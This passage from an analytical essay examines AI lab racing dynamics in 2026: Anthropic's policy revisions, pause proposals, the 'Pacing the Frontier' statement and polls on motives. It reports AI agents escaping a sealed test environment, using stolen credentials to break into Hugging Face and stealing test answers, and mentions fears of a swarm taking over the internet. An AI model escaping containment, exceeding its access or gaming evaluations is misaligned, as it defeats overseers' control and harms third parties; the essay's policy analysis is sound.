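The last of these would be a problem even without competitors. If nobody can meet a standard, a company that promises to pause until it does may have to stop for years. Competitors are what make stopping so expensive, and Anthropic's leaders were open about that. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported, and a board member wrote that the company would no longer be tying itself to the mast. (Odysseus asked his sailors to tie him there because he knew that he would want to steer towards the rocks.)

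Anthropic's argument that pausing alone could make the world less safe depends on its having more influence on its rivals' caution than on their speed. Suppose two careless labs each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful third lab has a 3% chance, and the three risks are independent. If the careful lab stops, the total risk is 19%. If it continues without affecting the others, the total is 21.4%. To break even, it would have to reduce each of the other labs' risk to about 8.6%. This may be possible, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. But a strong competitor can also make the others hurry. If that raises their risk to 11% each, the total is 23.2%. Anthropic offered evidence only about its influence on their caution.

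The new policy still includes some promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises apply to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead is significant |
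| Every competitor near the frontier can show that its risks are contained | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the other three. It is also the situation that is dangerous in most of the race models. The promise in the second row is a conditional commitment, the kind that suits an assurance game, but one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Joliot set Szilard much the same condition in 1939.

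Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. The company had always called the policy a living document, and it announced the change publicly. Still, dropping a commitment that others expect a company to keep is defection in the sense used here, even when the company announces it. The change is also hard to reconcile with the pledge Anthropic signed in Seoul in 2024, which made no exception for careless competitors. By Anthropic's own account, nobody had yet exploited its restraint. It acted because it expected that somebody would, which is the fear Jervis put at the centre of the security dilemma.

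National loyalty played almost no part in the February argument, in which the rivals were other developers in any country. Any loyalty was to the idea of Anthropic as one of the "responsible developers" the world could not do without. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

### A pause, if everyone joins

On 4 June Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development. Its report *When AI Builds Itself* disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company as wanting the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". According to Axios, no frontier lab had explicitly asked for a globally coordinated pause mechanism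 before.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a pause only if several well-funded labs near the frontier, in more than one country, would "agree to stop under the same conditions". They would also need rules for starting and ending the pause, and somebody to oversee it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* notes that Anthropic considered a lone pause easier to arrange but mostly pointless, because whoever kept going would take the lead. This was consistent with what Anthropic had written in February. Anthropic did not say which labs would have to stop before it would stop too, so its position was not yet a conditional commitment that a competitor could accept.

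OpenAI had published a different view the day before. It wanted "democratic governments" to set the rules and thought decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic was waiting for other labs and OpenAI was waiting for governments, so in June neither had a reason to slow down yet. By specifying democratic governments, OpenAI also left out China, whose labs would have to join any pause that met Anthropic's conditions.

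Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary published on 17 June, gave Chinese readers a less flattering explanation by pointing out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The timing is suggestive but hard to interpret, because warnings that a company may lose control of its product could frighten investors, while the claim that the product can nearly build its own successor could attract them. A worldwide pause would also have preserved Anthropic's position near the top of the field. Since the proposal required nothing of Anthropic until others agreed, it is equally weak evidence of sincerity and of a sales pitch.

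### "Pacing the Frontier"

The mood changed after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a sealed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two models, one of them unreleased, found an unknown flaw that let them onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and take the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected it to its testing. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its model training because of it. The company also deactivated the unreleased model. The pause did not depend on what competitors did, so it shows that a lab can stop some of its work unilaterally during a race.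 It leaves open whether other labs would have waited if the pause had lasted for months.

A week later, on 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that would follow once AI automated AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

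In one sentence, the signers named two of the loyalties covered in this history, to company and to country, and treated both as pressures they could not resist alone. They did not describe either rival as an enemy.

Many of the signers were senior. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment also signed. SpaceX, which by then owned Musk's xAI, was notably absent. A count by Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz, found 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of employees based on LinkedIn staff numbers. These percentages understate support among researchers because the staff totals include people in jobs such as sales and law.

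Nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, but only about one in thirty signed this one. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI had since grown more than tenfold, and in 2023 the employees' shares and teams were at stake. But it does suggest that people are much more willing to sign a letter about a threat to their own company than one about a danger to everybody.

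Anthropic wrote "We support this petition", and OpenAI accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help with work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had already raised the need for pacing with White House officials. Unlike the Google employees who protested against Project Maven in 2018, many of the July signers were agreeing with their employers. They therefore risked less, and their signatures are weaker evidence of what they would do if their employers changed course.

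Critics disagreed about whether the statement was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but complained that the signers were understating the danger. He thought that if they believed their product might destroy civilisation, they should have begun by saying so. Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because people who disagree about whether it is time to slow down can still agree to prepare for it. Both may be correct, since the mild wording attracted many signers but contained no promise to delay work that any of them could break.

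Asking Washington made some sense, because the government had just shown that it could restrain the labs. In April Anthropic had revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and officials began to act as gatekeepers. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The US government could do for American labs what journal editors and funders had done for scientists in 1940 and 1975. It had no such power over Chinese labs, and Nolan found that its interventions so far had few rules and little transparency.

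### Four rivals in nine hours

The labs' own slowdowns were short. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its next model, Astra, over cybersecurity worries. By 11 September the model was on sale, and demand was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The same day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told a staff meeting about a possible voluntary pause, coordinated with rival labs. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week had put the subject on front pages, and the midterm elections were less than two months away.

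On Saturday 12 September, the heads of the rival labs endorsed slowing AI development one after another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Washington time, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. An hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and at 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but added that the details needed working through.

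In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet by turning ordinary computers into a network it controlled. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He thought current models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

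Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each lab, then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other labs did. Altman matched that commitment the same day, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The second step ran into competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on how much they will produce or when, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant a waiver. Competition law was a real obstacle, but it also gave every lab a respectable reason to wait.

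None of the four men specified a speed, a date or any work that would have to be delayed. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The executives said they were motivated by fear of AI, and the Hugging Face attack makes that believable. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected pacing to have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Rivals can share this reason because a scandal at one lab damages all of them. Musk also had a business interest, since Anthropic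 was a major customer for his data centres, as Berkowitz notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

Amodei had left OpenAI after years of quarrels with Altman, and Musk had sued the company, but these feuds evidently did not prevent agreement. Agreeing to a general statement, however, is an easy test of whether rivals can cooperate despite their feuds. It would be harder for a lab to leave a finished model unreleased because a competitor whom its chief executive dislikes had promised to do the same.

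The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's plan would stop open-source development and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump official, warned that adversaries without such scruples would catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they refused, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The dare would fairly test whether the companies would make sacrifices for the restraint they advocated, but not whether they sincerely wanted joint restraint. In an assurance game, even a player who strongly wants joint restraint will decline to go first if he expects the others to race.

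### The lead over China

Anthropic barely mentioned rivalry with China in its February argument, but in September it treated that rivalry as a limit on how much AI development could slow. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies led their authoritarian rivals, by which he mainly meant China. If American labs slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security.

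The lead therefore limits how much time American labs can devote to extra caution. Suppose they are eight months ahead and China carries on at full speed. They can then take at most eight extra months before China catches up. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so they would be 4 to 16 months short even after using the whole lead. They could make up the difference only by slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it.

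Amodei also wrote in the essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is true only if China slows too, voluntarily or otherwise. Coordination among American labs can preserve each lab's position relative to the others, but time spent on caution shortens their common lead over a country that doesn't slow down.

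On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the U.S. government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Chinese officials could easily see a plan for staying ahead in a proposal that has the United States slow down only as much as its lead allows and protect that lead by withholding chips, even if Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI is sincere. Berkowitz found no comparable rush to slow down among Chinese developers.

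As with Amodei's 2024 essay, fear of dictatorship could explain the wish to keep the lead even without group loyalty. In practice, though, the labs' call for everyone to slow down applied first to everyone on one side.

### What the labs did next

By 30 November Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He added that the White House had advocated similar steps across the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. But these steps concern oversight, and a company could take all of them without slowing down.

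Commercial pressure continued. Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before that essay appeared, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). According to Berkowitz, Altman had said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. If he was right, Anthropic's listing made it harder for the company to be cautious.

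Releasing stronger models would not break a promise made in September, because nobody had promised fewer models, and a release does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner. But Amodei had also written that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI, and a rapid run of much stronger models would be hard to reconcile with the spirit of that statement. Hassabis had endorsed only the general direction. The September statements seem too vague for anyone to break, so they were a weak restraint even if all four men meant them.

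Amodei's November essay contained better evidence of restraint. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.) Lotz reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced it. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors.

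Amodei judged the six-week delay by the ground lost in the race, calling it "very substantial" because American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, judged it by how long it would postpone dangerous capabilities. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimates a median of only two or three days, although it thinks its model's figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay and other labs are not waiting.

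The 14-day wait does better because it interrupts the process of each model helping to build the next, and it applies again to every new model. If labs kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed a legal requirement for an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Under the same forecasting model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are all medians of very wide ranges, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

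If the estimates are even roughly right, the delay set Anthropic back several weeks against its competitors and slowed the rest of the industry by a few days. That supports its February claim that one lab can't do much alone. The delay looks better when judged by its stated aims, since six weeks of work on security and alignment could make that particular model safer however little it slows the industry.

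Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy contains the same trade-off. He wants a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be responsible. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a good practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. But he concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to run both races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and thinks this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate.

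OpenAI was seeking a separate agreement. Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover how hard it is to pace AI, let alone get every frontier developer to agree. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Brockman asked the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been the closest rivals since 2021, thus published plans for joint restraint on the same day. Anthropic's plan relied mainly on legislation and a speed limit, while OpenAI's relied on a ceiling that the labs would agree among themselves, and a lab could support either plan while waiting for the other to fail.

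### A hotline and chip controls

The United States and China also cooperated a little alongside their rivalry. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it. A hotline addresses part of the security dilemma because it can keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It does not oblige anyone to build less.

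Amodei wants coordination with China on AI safety, but he also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls. He supports three chip bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such controls may slow Chinese labs, but China has not agreed to them, so they do little to build the trust that an assurance game requires. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could be built safely, the company would stop developing it.

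Lifland's group would reverse the order. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. America would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing. This plan resembles the cooperative opening that helped players who had misread each other in Plous's laboratory games. The risk, as Sakharov described, is that the other government takes restraint for a trick or a weakness.

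The two plans differ partly over how long safety will take. Amodei writes as if a year or two of careful work in the United States could make the risks very small. If so, the American lead provides most of the time needed for caution, and an agreement with China is helpful but not essential. Lifland thinks safety will take many years, far longer than the lead could cover. In that case, every measure that helps the United States stay ahead has to be weighed against the chance that it makes an agreement harder to reach.

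## Loyalty, money or belief: evidence on motives

Amodei says he wants to protect the American lead because he fears what dictators would do with powerful AI. His rivals say fear of AI itself makes them want to slow down. Executives have reasons to make their motives look good. People in surveys and experiments have less to gain from a particular answer, but most of them will never decide whether to train a model.

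### Americans and the idea of a race

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read a short news article with one of three messages:

- **Nationalist.** The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, according to a senior National Security Council official.
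- **War risk.** The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, according to Elon Musk.
- **Common humanity.** The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and people should use AI for everyone's good, according to Stephen Hawking.

Everyone then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was to cooperate with China, even if America gave up some of its advantages. Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

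The nationalist message did not raise support for investment, but this may not show that patriotism is hard to arouse. Even the people who read no article had just learned that both countries were spending billions on an arms race, so the message may have added little. The war-risk result is also less certain than it looks, because the common-humanity article carried the same warning and changed very little. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the difference may have been due to chance.

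On average, respondents weakly agreed with both policies. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so people who wanted to invest were about as likely as anyone else to want to cooperate. Support for military AI is therefore a poor measure of hostility to China.

Gallup tested whether a rival's behaviour changes support for autonomous AI weapons. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 48% of Americans opposed developing these weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations were building them first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* adds that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%.

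If we assume for simplicity that nobody moved the other way, 39% wanted the weapons in either case, 32% never wanted them, and 14% wanted them only if another country went first. That last group answered like players in an assurance game. Fear explains their answers better than loyalty does, since someone who simply wanted America to win would have wanted the weapons from the start. The 39% may include such people, but it may also include people who think the weapons would save soldiers' lives. Axios put China in its headline, but Gallup describes its question as being about other nations in general, so the shift is weak evidence of feelings towards China in particular.

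### Wanting to lead

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. In it, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, but they were neither more nor less worried about China. RAND concludes that the worry comes from broader views of competition with China and has little to do with AI.

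This is the best sign of enmity in the American polls, because the feeling doesn't seem to depend on what people know about the technology. But "concern" is a broad word. A person who fears the Chinese army would worry about a Chinese lead in almost any field, and wouldn't mind if Canada came first.

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) provides data for checking one version of the fear explanation. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. Three times as many thought China was ahead as thought America was. If people want America to lead because they fear being behind, the groups most likely to think China is ahead should care most about leading.

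| Group | China is ahead | Leading is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 36% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 34% |
| Republicans and leaners | 30% | 54% |

The pattern is the opposite. That counts against fear of falling behind as a simple explanation, although people who badly want their country to lead may also prefer to believe that it does. The gap between the parties suggests that loyalty to the president also matters. President Trump has made AI dominance a slogan, and some Republicans may support it more out of loyalty to him than out of rivalry with China.

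### How much the lead is worth to people

It is easy to tell a survey that you want your country to win when the question doesn't mention what you might have to give up. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 79% of Americans thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, but 80% would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters that named China as the rival and raised the possibility of falling behind it.

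A Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025) also mentioned China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked twice about the speed of development, the second time after respondents had considered the threat of China leading the world in AI.

| Source | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules though AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
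| Balara | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz | Stricter rules though China may take the lead, or looser rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| America's New Majority Project | Limits on AI, or development as fast as possible, after considering a Chinese lead | 50% to 33% |

Before the reminder about China, 19% of the last group wanted the fastest development. That share rose by 14 percentage points after the reminder, but the reminder may have persuaded fewer people than that, because anyone who hears the same question twice with a warning in between can guess what the pollster is looking for. The Fox poll's wording biases answers in the other direction, toward caution, because hardly anyone wants to oppose being careful.

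The respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did, and voters may feel differently once China is ahead. Even so, a public that cared most about winning would probably have answered differently. Swartz also reports that in March 2025 a majority supported slowing China's AI development. That goal, like the American chip controls, concerns America's position relative to China's, and a voter could hold it out of either fear or ill will.

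### Opinion in China and elsewhere

Much of the research covers only Americans, but in December 2025 Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices without asking them to explain their reasons.

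People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. An agreement would have to include China and the United States, the two countries whose citizens showed no preference for international rules. National pride could explain this result, but so could trust in one's own government or a belief that the leading countries have more to lose from shared rules. The preference for international rules was also weak. Across all seven countries, putting safety first affected people's choices about four times as much as making the rules international. In China, the preference for safety was too small to rule out chance.

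Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, compared possible sources of support for military AI among 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI is generally beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use.

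Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people see military AI as a strategic necessity. If they are right, frightening the public about AI may not produce restraint, because people who fear the technology may conclude that their own army needs it. In the race models, a government that becomes more afraid of disaster always becomes more careful. The models leave out the possibility that a warning about disaster also makes a rival's AI look more dangerous.

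An experiment in China comes closer to testing loyalty itself. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded some internet users of the AI competition with America or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Those users became more willing to share personal data with private companies and more likely to see data as important to the competitiveness of Chinese AI companies. Giving up some privacy to help one's own side resembles putting a token into the helping pool in Halevy's game.

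Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to nationalism, mainly because it was stronger among men and people with a college education. They are inferring the motive from which groups showed a stronger effect, and those groups differ from others in other ways too. Respondents also only made statements about sharing data, which is easier than sharing it. The fieldwork is fairly old, as Larsen (2021) scheduled it for May to September 2021 in *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, before the chip controls of 2022.

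Chinese officials seem to have been driven more by fear than by national pride. Programmable Mutter's *Why China is going it alone on technology* describes a computer analysis of the phrases in Chinese government documents from 2005 to 2022. Worry about depending on foreign technology rose twice, when officials discovered what the United States could do and what it was doing. Officials driven mainly by national pride would have had less reason to wait for American actions before calling for self-reliance. However, the documents may not reveal officials' real motives, because officials wrote what they found useful to write.

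### Researchers and security officials

AI researchers as a whole are not especially keen to race. In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 of them, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should (Tech Brew, 2025). In the same survey, 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to human-level AI. That belief makes racing easier to justify, as in Anthropic's "calculated bet".

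Machine-learning researchers with first degrees from China view some kinds of defence work more favourably than others. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they rated colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons at −0.89 on average, where zero is neutral, compared with 0.21 for surveillance and 0.38 for military logistics. These figures are rough, with only about 40 answers on each, but patriotism alone would not produce such a gap between weapons and logistics.

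For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked whether labs would release models that could speed up AI research. In ten interviews, researchers said that the need for revenue and investment would push labs to release them. In twelve, they said that labs would hold them back to protect their advantage over competitors. None of the most common reasons was about beating China. One startup founder said that the labs "need to and want to win against each other", then immediately brought up the $20 billion a year they have to raise.

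The interviews also suggest why people in a lab think alike. Participants at the labs said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities to join them, and that managers encourage talk of AI improving itself. One academic said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Hiring, conversation and career worries can all produce a shared conviction, and from outside it may look like loyalty. (Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the interviews are better for finding possible motives than for counting them.)

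The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" provides a larger set of stated reasons. When akrolsmir copied it, 1,134 people had signed and 70 of them had left public comments. About a dozen blamed competition among labs or commercial pressure. Jon Wolverton of Google thought competition forced the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks, and his colleague Toby Scales did not want "the demands of capital markets" alone to shape the technology. Three commenters mentioned China, and two of them hoped to work with it. Only Dylan Moore asked for America to keep its advantage, and nobody wrote that they wanted their own lab to win.

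Chang Sun of OpenAI gave perhaps the clearest account of the security dilemma, warning that if everyone hurries out of fear of one another, each will be tempted to trade safety for speed. But the people who signed are the least likely to race out of loyalty, because anyone who wanted their lab or country to win at all costs had no reason to sign. All but five of the commenters gave their names, so their managers could read what they wrote. Most of them explained why labs race rather than why they themselves work at one.

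National security professionals are a harder test, since many have spent their careers serving one country. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 of them between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government. When asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, 35% said less than 1% and 12% said 20% or more.

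These limits can be converted into levels of enmity, e, using the 2013 race model. Suppose a country is certain to lose a race unless it accepts a probability r of disaster, and that if it accepts, it wins unless the disaster happens. Accepting the risk is worth 1 − r and losing is worth 1 − e, so the country should accept any r smaller than e. A person who refuses any risk above 1% therefore has an enmity of at most 0.01, while one who would accept 20% has an enmity of at least 0.2. People are bad at judging small probabilities, and the survey defined catastrophe as at least ten million deaths, a threshold short of extinction. Even so, most of those who named a limit considered a rival's victory far less bad than a disaster.

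Only 56 respondents gave usable answers about both the risk they expected and the risk they would accept. Of these, 45% expected more risk than they would accept, and another 16% put the two in the same range. People worried about AI may be overrepresented, because the survey relied on personal networks and was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. On the other hand, the survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Tkeshelashvili says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that she is sure such incidents would have influenced the answers.

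If these professionals are at all typical, American policy is riskier than many of the people who carry it out would choose, and their private loyalties cannot explain why. An official who thinks the risk is too high can still work on the programme because someone else sets the policy.

### Money

If money were the main motive, people and companies should keep promises when doing so costs them little and drop them when it costs a lot. Google's record fits this pattern well, since it gave up a small Pentagon contract in 2018 and dropped its weapons pledge months before winning a much larger contract. OpenAI's staff also had a financial reason to demand Altman's return, because his removal put a planned share sale at risk.

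Money is a weaker explanation for the choices of people who gave it up. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, which probably cost it billions, and Coxon resigned two months before his shares would have vested. Money explains government decisions even less well. The American chip controls cost American companies sales, and the Soviet officials behind the hydrogen bomb had no shares that would gain value from it. Profit may explain much of the race between companies, but the race between countries needs another explanation, even if companies are happy to profit from it.

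### Careers and curiosity

People who care mainly about their careers are likely to speak up when other jobs are easy to find and keep quiet when they are not. Google roughly fits this pattern. Thousands of its employees protested in 2018, when engineers were scarce, but no comparable protest followed the firings of 2024. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave only after Microsoft had promised them jobs. But career worries mostly make people go along with whatever their employer, funder or journal rewards. The same worries helped enforce restraint among biologists in the 1970s and helped prevent it at Los Alamos, so they cannot explain why an institution chose to race.

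If scientists are driven by curiosity, they should carry on after their rival has dropped out, as most did at Los Alamos in 1944. They should also not much mind who finds the answer, as long as they can read it. Modern labs fit this second prediction badly, since they compete to be first and keep their best methods secret. Secrecy may even attract curious researchers to these labs, because anyone who wants to see the most advanced models has to join a company that has one.

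### Belief in one's own lab

People who race only because they trust their own lab's caution should leave when they lose that trust, and should be content for a more careful lab to win. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 partly over trust, and Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 over safety. But the evidence goes against the second prediction, since OpenAI never acted on its promise to help a careful rival, and Sutskever was unhappy with the idea of a merger with Anthropic.

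If the staff of three labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two of the three groups are wrong. Something other than the evidence must be supporting the belief in those labs, possibly loyalty, self-interest or the habit of hiring people who already agree. People tend to think well of groups they belong to, so belief and loyalty are not wholly separate explanations.

### Do companies use China as an excuse?

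The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that polls voters on AI, sets out the argument that premature rules would forfeit AI's benefits and "cede strategic ground to China". Swartz lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks among those who have made it. Critics reply that companies benefit from the argument whether or not it is true. One security professional surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worried that officials who depend on industry for expertise let companies "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest".

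If companies used China merely as an excuse, they would bring it up only when doing so saved them money. OpenAI's use of China to argue against copyright rules fits that pattern. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It wants strict chip controls, which handicap its Chinese competitors, but Amodei also opposed banning state AI laws, a measure others defended by citing China.

The companies answer that the competition is real. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, gives them some support, reporting in July that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down and had spent the year closing the gap. A Chinese professor interviewed by Field and colleagues gave a less dramatic explanation, that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Both may be right, because Chinese companies can be real competitors even if their motives are commercial,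 and American companies can cite that competition out of self-interest. A lobbyist's argument can be correct even if the lobbyist profits from it, but the profit is a good reason to ask for evidence from somebody who doesn't stand to gain.

### What can be separated

To separate fear from loyalty, a survey has to ask what people would want if the threat were gone. Gallup came closest by asking about AI weapons with and without a foreign competitor. None of these surveys asked Americans whether they would still want to lead if inspectors confirmed that China had stopped, or asked Chinese respondents the same about the United States. Nor did anyone ask lab employees how they would feel if an equally careful competitor finished first. When a question describes a race between sides, people who say that winning is important may only be accepting that description.

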